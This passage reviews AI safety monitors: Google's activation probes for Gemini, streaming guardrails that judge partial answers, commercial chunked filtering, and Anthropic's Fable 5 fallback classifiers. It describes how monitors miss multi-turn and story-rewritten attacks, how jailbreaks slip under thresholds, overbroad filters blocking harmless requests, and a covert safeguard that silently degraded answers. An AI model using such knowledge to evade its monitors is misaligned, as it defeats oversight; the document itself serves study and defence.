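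Weights of 50 and 5 might suggest that Google considers a wrong flag ten times as bad as a missed attack. However, the weights apply to error rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. With base rate π and the costs c_FP and c_FN from the cost-based rule, the expected harm per request is

(1 − π) × c_FP × (share of ordinary requests flagged) + π × c_FN × (share of attacks missed)

Minimising this gives the same threshold as the weights when

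(1 − π)c_FP / (πc_FN) = 50/5 = 10

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then with these weights one missed attack counts as much as about 100 wrong flags. If one in 100,000 is an attack, it counts as much as about 10,000. The weights therefore combine a judgement about harm with an assumption about the base rate, and the study gives a number for neither. It explains the weights by saying that real attacks are very rare (the text has "true negatives", presumably a slip) and that the monitor should almost never flag ordinary prompts, though an occasional flag on a benign security question is acceptable.

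The weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold because, according to the study's breakdown of its data, the validation prompts included only short ordinary requests and short attacks. Benign security questions counted only in the final test score.

The validation set was also fairly small, with 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only about eight ordinary prompts would score above the threshold, so a few odd prompts could move it noticeably. The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the validation data. The ordinary test prompts were all about code, which none of the ordinary validation prompts involved. A threshold that works only on the kind of traffic used to choose it should therefore do badly on the test.

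### Inputs much longer than the training data

Longer inputs caused the most trouble. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because long prompts produce so many activations that training becomes slow and expensive. But Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several complete software projects. To test long inputs, they placed attack requests before, after or between large collections of code. They also made harmless inputs, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, from ordinary coding requests.

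| Test result | Mean linear probe | Plain attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
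| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The mean linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request contains 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, which is clearly suspicious. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 average of a prompt with no harmful request.

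An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, which helps with short prompts but not enough with very long ones. Suppose each harmful token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one. The harmful tokens then carry 99.8% of the total weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt they carry only about 4%, because there are almost 900,000 ordinary tokens, and the score is about −0.5.

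The researchers' selected probe takes the attention-weighted average over a sliding window of ten tokens instead of the whole prompt:

v̄_t = Σ(α_j × v_j) / Σα_j, summed over the ten tokens ending at t

score = the highest v̄_t anywhere in the prompt

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j (alpha) is its attention weight. In the example, at least one window lies entirely inside the harmful request and scores 10, so the prompt scores 10 no matter how much code surrounds the request. With this change, the probe missed 3% of long attacks instead of 88%, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

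Taking the highest score also gives a long prompt more chances to set off a false alarm. If each harmless window has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a harmless prompt with 1,000 windows has about a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one with 900,000 windows has about a 59% chance. One of the study's designs, which took the highest-scoring single token for each of 20 attention heads (parallel sets of weights), flagged 82% of long ordinary inputs. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed a linear probe with a moving average for long inputs. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 14% of long ordinary inputs and 75% of the benign security conversations.

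The selected probe's 1.23% is much better, but it represents ten wrong flags among only 812 long ordinary inputs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly twice that.

Training on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained that way missed 1.3% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at one that takes the highest scores across the prompt. That probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, with no statistically significant difference from the selected probe.

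The new design helped much less with other kinds of unfamiliar input. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, and its training data included only 41 such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The language model monitors missed fewer of both, but even Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the stories. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

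A monitor can also fail when users behave as before, because an update to the model can change a probe's scores for the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and left them unchanged through 16 updates of publicly available models. In 18 comparisons, two of them repeats on a second dataset, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

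AUROC, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, barely changed in these tests. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. If an update adds 2 to every score, the order stays the same and so does AUROC, but many more benign prompts may cross the old threshold. Shire and Kim found an easy remedy. The operator keeps the benign prompts used to set the threshold, scores them again with the new model and resets the threshold. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase, without any new labels. Their study assumes that the operator updates the model and keeps the old probe, but it gives no evidence that Google does this with Gemini.

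### Asking a language model about the uncertain cases

The Google researchers also combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score at or below the lower threshold, flags those that score at or above the upper one, and has the language model decide the rest.

Unlike the first stage of Anthropic's cascade, Google's probe can flag a prompt by itself, so prompts with high scores also need no language model call. The danger is that a harmless prompt with a high score is flagged without a second check.

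To find good thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide a growing share of prompts, working inward from both ends of the score range. The probe accepts the prompts with the lowest scores and flags those with the highest. Each prompt it decides saves a call to the language model and changes the weighted error, sometimes lowering it, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. At each step, the method takes prompts from whichever end adds less error per call saved. An operator with a fixed budget could also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds, but the researchers warn that an attacker could then resend a prompt until it happened to get through.

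Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers report that combining the two can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures may describe different settings. If every call cost the same, judging 8% of prompts would cost about one twelfth as much as judging them all, and an appendix gives the share of prompts sent on as about 3%.

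The improvement in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings. The researchers also drew the published curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which may make the result look better than it is, as in Anthropic's offline comparisons. They argue that this is a minor problem because they varied only one parameter.

As with human review, passing uncertain cases to a language model works only if the probe is uncertain about the right ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by its own account the first work to combine such probes with language models in a cascade, also relied on the probe's uncertainty. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) show two ways this can fail. In one case, a probe correctly rated a question about a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the system passed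 it on and the language model wrongly rated it high-stakes. In another, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the probe was confident that the conversation was low-stakes, so the system never consulted the language model, which would have rated it correctly.

Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict how much the language model would help:

value of asking = P_model(correct answer) − P_probe(correct answer)

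The value was −0.95 for the wrist scan, so asking did harm, and about +1 for the car. Their system asks only when the predicted value exceeds a threshold, which they set to keep the share of calls within a budget with 90% confidence. When up to 35% of prompts could go to a strong language model, this improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over sending the most uncertain prompts. They tested it on high-stakes conversations in general, and nobody has shown the same gain for cyberattack requests.

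### Whose errors the weights count

The Google study is inconsistent about whether its probes beat language models. According to the text, one probe, a variant of the selected probe that takes the highest-scoring single tokens, "outperforms all LLMs". But in the main results table, that probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The probe beats only Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models, which has an error of 3.71%.

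The claim may date from an earlier draft. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. In an appendix that uses the old weights, the selected probe does beat Flash, with a weighted error of 0.88% against Flash's 1.32%. Under the new weights it loses, with 2.64% against 2.04%. Flash gives a verdict instead of a score, so it has no threshold to adjust, and its decisions were identical in both comparisons.

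Changing the weights nearly halved the share of short attacks the probe missed, from 16.71% to 8.58%, but more than tripled the share of ordinary short requests it flagged, from 0.21% to 0.7%. In a million short requests that include 1,000 attacks, the probe would catch about 81 more attacks and wrongly flag about 4,900 more ordinary requests, or about 60 for each additional attack caught. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error, so the new weights may have selected a different run as well as a different threshold.

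If the smallest weight, the one on benign security questions and conversations, rose from 2 to 7, the ranking would reverse again and the same probe at the same threshold would beat Flash. This calculation averages the errors within each of the three kinds of test set before applying the formula, because that reproduces the published totals and applying the formula equally to all nine sets doesn't. On those averages, the selected probe flags 9.1% of the benign security questions and conversations, compared with 16.9% for Flash. Flash does better on the other two kinds. It flags 0.5% of ordinary traffic, compared with 1.0% for the probe, and misses 11.5% of attacks, compared with 16.5%.

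No measurement can settle whether 2 or 7 is right. Errors that affect ordinary users have a weight of 50, those that affect victims of cyberattacks have a weight of 5, and those that affect security staff, teachers and students have a weight of 2. Google's choice makes sense for a general chatbot, where most people never ask about hacking, but it allows a monitor to be much more disruptive for people who work in security. At the selected probe's 6.71% flag rate, someone who sent 20 questions like those in the test in a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors were independent. The test questions deliberately resemble attacks, so a normal working day should bring fewer wrong flags. A company that offers Gemini to security teams would still have good reason to put their questions in the validation set, where they can affect the threshold, and to give them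 a much higher weight.

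## Streaming guardrails: judging an answer before it is complete

Google's probes for Gemini check a request before the answer begins, but a monitor for the answer has to judge text that the chatbot is still writing. At 40 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes 10 seconds. If the monitor waits for the end, the user either looks at an empty screen for those 10 seconds or reads the whole answer before it is checked. A monitor that judges each piece as it arrives, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, can act sooner, but it has less context and may stop harmless answers.

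### One harmless sentence, checked three ways

Suppose a user asks about cold remedies and the chatbot replies, "It is easy to overdose on paracetamol, because many cold remedies contain it too, so read the label before you combine two." (Paracetamol is the painkiller Americans call acetaminophen.) The advice is sound, but the first seven words could also introduce instructions for self-harm.

A token-level monitor gives a new verdict after every token. At "overdose" it has processed only five words of the answer, and if it acts on a high score, the user sees an unfinished sentence and perhaps a warning. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word to illustrate how a token-level monitor may stop an answer at "overdose" even when the passage is about preventing one.

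A sentence-level monitor waits for the full stop, which comes about 0.6 seconds after the start. By then the sentence includes the advice about labels, so the monitor will probably let it through. If the chatbot had put a full stop after "paracetamol", however, the monitor would have had to judge the same seven words without that advice.

A whole-answer monitor checks the complete answer, so it doesn't need to predict what comes next. It would easily clear this answer. But if the chatbot had gone on to describe a fatal dose, the monitor would have detected it only after the chatbot had written the whole answer.

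### Teaching a monitor to judge unfinished text

Most safety datasets label only complete answers, even though a harmful answer may start harmlessly. To address this, Anthropic weighted tokens when it trained its probe. The developers of the Qwen language models instead looked for the point at which each answer becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the resulting token-level monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream.

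To label an answer, the developers cut it off after each token and had several language models continue it. A whole-answer guard model then judged the continuations. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a large language model read only the text up to the cut and judged whether it was already unsafe. This second check was necessary because some models continue even innocent text harmfully. The developers labelled the first token that met both conditions, and everything after it, as harmful, and everything before it as safe.

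The finished monitor labels each new token safe, controversial or unsafe, and flags the answer after two tokens in a row are labeled controversial or unsafe. A single such label at "overdose" would not stop the paracetamol sentence, but labels at both "overdose" and "on" would.

Judging partial text made the monitor slightly less accurate. The report measures accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of harmful answers caught. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the whole-answer version of the same size. Human annotators also marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and the monitor's first flag fell inside that sentence about 86% of the time. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder to judge because reasoning text is long and informal. The monitor detected harmful content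 within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these answers.

Like Anthropic's exchange classifier, the token-level monitor does not need to reread earlier text. If a service instead sent the whole text so far to an ordinary guard model after every 32 tokens, the guard would read 32 tokens, then 64, then 96, and so on. For a 1,024-token answer, that adds up to 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the answer's length.

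### Predicting where the answer is going

Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to recognise text that is already harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. They also cut answers short and had language models continue them, but they kept the average score instead of searching for a boundary. Four models each wrote four continuations, and the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard scored the results from 0 to 1:

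target = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

Suppose 2 of the 16 continuations of "It is easy to overdose on paracetamol" score 1 and the rest score 0. The training target is the average, 0.125, so the monitor learns that continuations of this opening are usually harmless. If 14 of 16 continuations of another opening give instructions for making a weapon, the target is 0.875, and the monitor can act before the first instruction appears. Once trained, StreamGuard predicts the average directly from the text so far, without generating continuations. It flags the answer when two scores in a row exceed the threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

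Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the same 813 harmful answers that the Qwen developers used. They counted a flag as on time if it came before the end of the sentence the annotators had marked.

| Result for the 8-billion-parameter versions | Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged on time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Flagged late | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Never flagged | 7.9% | 4.9% |
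| Harmless answers flagged (XSTest) | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Average F1 on six sets of answers | 80.4 | 81.9 |

XSTest contains harmless answers whose wording resembles harmful ones, so StreamGuard's better detection does not seem to come from flagging more answers indiscriminately. The improvement is small, about 24 fewer missed answers out of 813. Qwen3Guard's whole-answer version still had a higher average F1, at 83.6.

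The timing test is also a weak test of prediction. All 813 answers are harmful, and in 91% of them the marked sentence is the first. A monitor that flagged every answer at the first word would always be on time. The XSTest result shows that StreamGuard does not flag everything, but neither test provides much evidence about long answers that turn harmful halfway through, where prediction should help most. The researchers also did not measure how much harmful text a user would see before the stop.

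When most continuations of an opening are harmful, StreamGuard will tend to stop the harmless ones too, even though its prediction was reasonable. How often this happens depends partly on how the developers build the training targets. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, on-time flags rose to 95.1% and false positives on XSTest rose to 6.8%. With the lowest score, they fell to 82.5% and 4.1%. Changing the targets therefore shifted the balance between on-time flags and false positives much as changing the threshold would, although the threshold stayed the same.

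StreamGuard is fast enough to keep up with the models in the test. Its largest version takes 9.5 milliseconds (ms) per decision, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes 9.8 ms to generate a token and a 70-billion-parameter one takes 99 ms. With the smaller model, the verdict on each token arrives, on average, just before the next token appears. If the chatbot took only 4 ms per token, two more tokens would reach the user before the verdict on the first, and the monitor would fall further behind with every token unless it checked several at once.

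### Checking each sentence behind a buffer

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. Their monitor, also called SentGuard, checks the text at sentence boundaries. The service holds each new chunk in a buffer while SentGuard checks it with the question and all the preceding text. If the probability of harm is below the threshold, the user sees the chunk. The chatbot writes the next chunk during the check, so it rarely has to pause.

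The training set, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations. The researchers split answers at punctuation marks and labelled the text up to a given split as safe, uncertain or unsafe. For harmful answers, they took more examples from around the first harmful sentence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model first on complete answers, then on a mixture of complete and partial ones. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the final model caught 89% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete answers.

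Yu and colleagues ran SentGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same five test sets:

| Test set | Caught within two sentences: Qwen3Guard-Stream | Caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Harmless answers flagged: Qwen3Guard-Stream | Harmless answers flagged: SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.6% | 83.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 92.0% | 98.3% | 15.3% | 15.2% |
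| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8% | 88.7% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 36.9% | 89.8% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

SentGuard caught more harmful answers early on every test set, with slightly more false positives on two of them. Its training data came from the same process as the StreamSafe test, so that result probably overstates its performance. The WildGuardTest result is stronger evidence. SentGuard's false positive rate averaged 7.4% but varied widely, and on Safe-RLHF it flagged about one in seven harmless answers.

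The same experiments show why a service can't simply run a whole-answer monitor repeatedly on partial text. Qwen3Guard's whole-answer version wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless answers in StreamSafe at some point, compared with 5% in XSTest. StreamSafe's answers include the model's reasoning, and each additional check of a harmless answer is another chance for error.

When SentGuard flagged a harmful answer, it had processed an average of between 5% (WildGuardTest) and 27% (BeaverTails) of the text. The user would see less than that because the buffer holds back the flagged chunk. Some of the released text may also have been harmless.

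The results in the SentGuard and StreamGuard papers don't show which monitor is better, although their test sets have several names in common. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter whole-answer version has an F1 of 70.5 on Safe-RLHF in the StreamGuard paper and 93.2 in the SentGuard paper, so the two teams can't have run the same test. The XSTest results look more compatible, with false positive rates of 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for SentGuard. But Qwen3Guard-Stream's rate differs by 0.8 points between the papers, far more than the gap between the two newer monitors.

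### A second check before stopping

A service can keep the speed of token-level checking and reduce false alarms by running a second check when a token is flagged. Wang and colleagues built FreoStream this way, using the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. When that model flags a token, a second version of it writes a short prediction of what the chatbot will say next, reasons about the text and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". For the paracetamol sentence, the second version might predict a warning about cold remedies and overrule the flag.

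The second model learned from 6,240 examples. The researchers ran a larger Qwen3Guard-Stream over harmful and harmless answers and kept those it flagged, so the examples include many false alarms, which the second model has to recognise. GPT-4o then predicted how each answer would continue from the flagged token, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the predictions with the real continuations so that the researchers could remove poor ones. GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning after being given the correct label.

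To measure false alarms, the researchers used four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They removed the chatbot's own outright refusals, then had GPT-5 judge whether the user received an answer. The second check cut the average refusal rate from 28.7% to 7.2% for answers from GPT-4o and from 20.9% to 9.4% for answers from DeepSeek-R1.

Requiring two flags can only reduce the number of stops, so it will also let some harmful answers through. Here, the share of successful jailbreaks rose only slightly against GPT-4o, from 12.0% to 12.5%, and hardly changed against DeepSeek-R1. Neither StreamGuard nor SentGuard was tested on these sets, so FreoStream's rates can't be compared with theirs.

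Wang and colleagues also retrained the first monitor to catch more jailbreaks. Training changes a model along a gradient, the direction in which its errors change fastest. They computed one gradient from token-level safety labels, g_s, and another from the reasoning examples, g_r, and kept only the part of g_r that lies along g_s:

g = g_s + c × g_s, where c = (g_r · g_s) / |g_s|²

Both terms are multiples of g_s, so if the formula is calculated over all the model's weights together, it changes the size of each training step but not its direction. The model then learns much as it would from the safety labels alone. With retraining, the share of successful jailbreaks against GPT-4o fell from 17.1% to 12.5%. The system without retraining scored almost the same as the original Qwen monitor (17.2%), which suggests that the comparison left out the additional training along with the formula. The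 gain may therefore come mostly from additional training on jailbroken answers. Two of the four attack methods in the test also appeared in the training data, although the monitor also improved on the other two.

The second check takes time because the model can write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. FreoStream runs it while the chatbot continues its answer. If the check takes one second and the service keeps showing text at 40 tokens a second, the user sees another 40 tokens before a justified stop. The researchers report that total processing time stays close to the original monitor's, but they do not measure how much harmful text reaches the user during the check.

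*PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for chatbots that accept images as well as text. Like Anthropic's probe, its first stage reads the chatbot's internal activations, and it passes only flagged content to a separate reasoning model. To save computation, it can update its internal state at every token but calculate a score only once every few tokens.

### Holding text back or showing it first

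Commercial services usually check text in chunks, and they either hold each chunk until the check finishes or show it at once and intervene afterwards. Defaults differ between services. Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting language models, holds text back by default, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In its optional asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends the text while the check runs.

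NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding monitors to chatbots, sends text to the user before checking it by default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it checks 200 tokens at a time and repeats 50 tokens from one chunk in the next, so that a sentence split between them keeps some context. An answer shorter than 200 tokens can therefore reach the user in full before its first check, and the answers Yu and colleagues used to measure delay averaged 160 tokens.

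Bedrock's agents use much smaller chunks, applying the guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). The first 50 characters of the paracetamol sentence end in the word "many", before any mention of cold remedies. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for a gateway that passes chatbot traffic to Amazon's checks, says that small chunks allow quicker rejection but require more checks, while large ones delay enforcement.

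The table shows the delay for a chatbot that writes 40 tokens a second, assuming that the service holds text back, that each check takes 36 ms, as SentGuard's do, and that 50 characters are about 12.5 tokens.

| Chunk size | Time to write the first chunk | Wait before any text appears | Checks in a 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens (SentGuard's average) | 0.25 s | 0.29 s | 40 |
| 50 characters (Bedrock agents) | 0.31 s | 0.35 s | 32 |
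| 50 tokens (Kong's example) | 1.25 s | 1.29 s | 8 |
| 200 tokens (NeMo Guardrails) | 5 s | 5.04 s | 2 |

Nearly all of the initial wait comes from filling the first chunk. After that, the checks add little as long as the monitor finishes one chunk before the chatbot has written the next. If the chatbot writes v tokens a second and a check takes r seconds, the smallest chunk that meets this condition is

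n = v × r

If a chatbot writes 40 tokens a second, SentGuard could keep up with chunks of two tokens. The llama-guard model that took 1.54 seconds per check in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* would need chunks of at least 62 tokens. With 50-character chunks, checked one at a time, it would take about 49 seconds to check an answer that takes 10 seconds to write. A slow monitor therefore needs large chunks, so users wait longer for the first text if the service holds it back for checking, or see more unchecked text if it doesn't.

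Yu and colleagues calculated the same effect by replaying their 160-token answers. If the chatbot paused for each of the 16 checks, the answer would finish 576 ms late. If it kept writing during the checks, only the last check would add time, and the delay would be 36 ms at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the chatbot would write a chunk in 31 ms, slightly faster than SentGuard could check it, and the delay would rise to 102.5 ms.

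If a service shows text before checking it, the main risk of a slow check is that users see harmful text before it is removed. With NeMo's default chunks and a check that takes 1.54 seconds, about 260 tokens could be on the screen when the check finishes, if the chatbot keeps writing in the meantime. The application can then delete them, but the user may already have read or copied them. This may be acceptable for a rude remark or an off-topic answer. For instructions that could help someone hurt themselves or others, the operator has good reason to hold the text back until it has been checked. A fast monitor and small chunks can keep that wait to about a third of a second.

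## Claude Fable 5: broad filters and a weaker model as fallback

When a monitor flags a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, a less capable model answers it instead. This enforcement action is milder than blocking, which leaves the user without an answer.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable differs in its monitors, which extend the company's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, whereas Fable's sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model.

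Anthropic reported on launch day that fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback, and acknowledged accepting "overly broad safeguards" to release the model sooner. The 5% comes from early data, before the general public had used Fable. It is the share of sessions with at least one fallback for any reason, and a session can contain dozens of requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier weapons monitor flagged. The rate would also have varied by user, from nearly every session for a biologist to perhaps none for an accountant.

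### What a flagged user receives

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how the company's own apps switch models automatically for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Claude runs the blocked request again on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flag pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface, or API, have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns no answer.

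The monitors check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a fallback without mentioning biology or hacking.

Fallback suits this kind of risk because Anthropic mainly wants to withhold Fable's extra ability, and much less the subject itself. If Opus can answer a question about viruses without adding to the danger, a wrong flag costs the user only the difference in quality between two answers. Under Elkan's cost rule, a cheaper mistake justifies a lower threshold. Let c_F be the cost of an unnecessary fallback and h the harm that remains when the weaker model answers a violating request. Falling back has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_F + ph, while letting Fable answer has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Falling back is cheaper when

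p > c_F / (c_F + c_FN − h)

Suppose a missed violation does 1,000 units of harm, a wrong refusal does 1 and an unnecessary fallback does 0.2. The weaker model's answer to a violating request still does 100. An operator that can only refuse should do so when the probability of a violation exceeds about 1 in 1,000. One that can fall back should do so at about 1 in 4,500, so it will interrupt many more harmless requests. Above about 0.8%, refusing is better than falling back, because the expected harm from the weaker model's answers outweighs the benefit to innocent users. Opus's own safeguards can still block a request after the switch.

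All this depends on h being small, and Anthropic's launch results don't measure h. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers prevented Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. But Anthropic had set the classifiers to block answers instead of passing the requests to Opus 4.8, so the tests don't show how much help a flagged attacker would still get from that model.

### Why harmless requests are blocked on purpose

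Many of Fable's wrong flags were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to look for vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. As a "safety margin", they also block requests that are probably harmless but close to the ambiguous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

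The margin allows for errors in the scores, including errors that attackers cause. Suppose harmful requests usually score 0.9, and a jailbreak lowers the score by 0.3. The disguised request then scores 0.6, so the monitor misses it with a threshold of 0.8 but catches it with a threshold of 0.5. The lower threshold also sends every harmless request scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 to the weaker model.

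In biology, even experts can find it hard to draw the boundary between legitimate and harmful requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that research might look much like a request from someone who wanted the poison.

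The launch filters reached far beyond such cases. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback when its writer asked Fable the day after release, but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. These anecdotes show how broad the filters were, but not how often they affected ordinary users.

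### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable also launched with a safeguard against helping other companies build advanced language models, and this one did not notify users when it was triggered. When the safeguard detected a request about, say, the infrastructure for training large models, Fable still answered, but less well. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, the 319-page document on the model's tests and risks.

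The system card, which Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists three methods Anthropic could use: changing the user's prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal activations to steer its behaviour, or applying a small set of retrained weights. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). That estimate covers only this safeguard and doesn't measure the share of sessions with a fallback.

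A hidden mistake does more harm than a visible one. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can use another product or treat the answer with caution. Without the notice, they might spend days following advice that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. People also can't report an error they don't know about, so the operator loses one of its main ways of finding false positives.

Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters and said its reasons for them were consistent. He objected to the hidden one, calling a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening the help that others got from it. A monitor that protects the public from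 a rival's carelessness also protects its operator from competition, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart when they can't see the monitor act.

The day after the release, Anthropic changed the policy so that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards have to be more robust, and so take longer to build, because people can probe them. The company also said that hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly and produce very few false positives.

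The reasoning is sound, but it counts mistakes without considering how much harm each one does. An attacker learns from every notice which side of the threshold a request fell on, so a visible monitor needs a wider margin, which catches more harmless requests. Anthropic warned in a statement to Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Even if the visible version wrongly flagged five times as many requests, it would do less damage overall as long as each hidden mistake did more than five times as much harm as a visible one. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully repair the lost trust.

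### The suspension and the July classifier

On 12 June, three days after Fable's public release, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities beyond it.

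That is plausible, although the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The episode also shows a drawback of wide margins. When someone completes a task that the monitor should have blocked, outsiders can't tell whether the operator considered the task dangerous or meant to block it only as a precaution, so a minor breach can look serious.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeated the figure and attributed it to the company. The figure applies to a single known technique and isn't an estimate of how many harmful requests the classifier catches overall. Anthropic also said the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during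 routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

### Narrower filters from August to November

In August, Anthropic made the biology filter much less strict. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

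The fallback model for biology requests had also improved, from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5, so users lost less when the filters still flagged a request wrongly.

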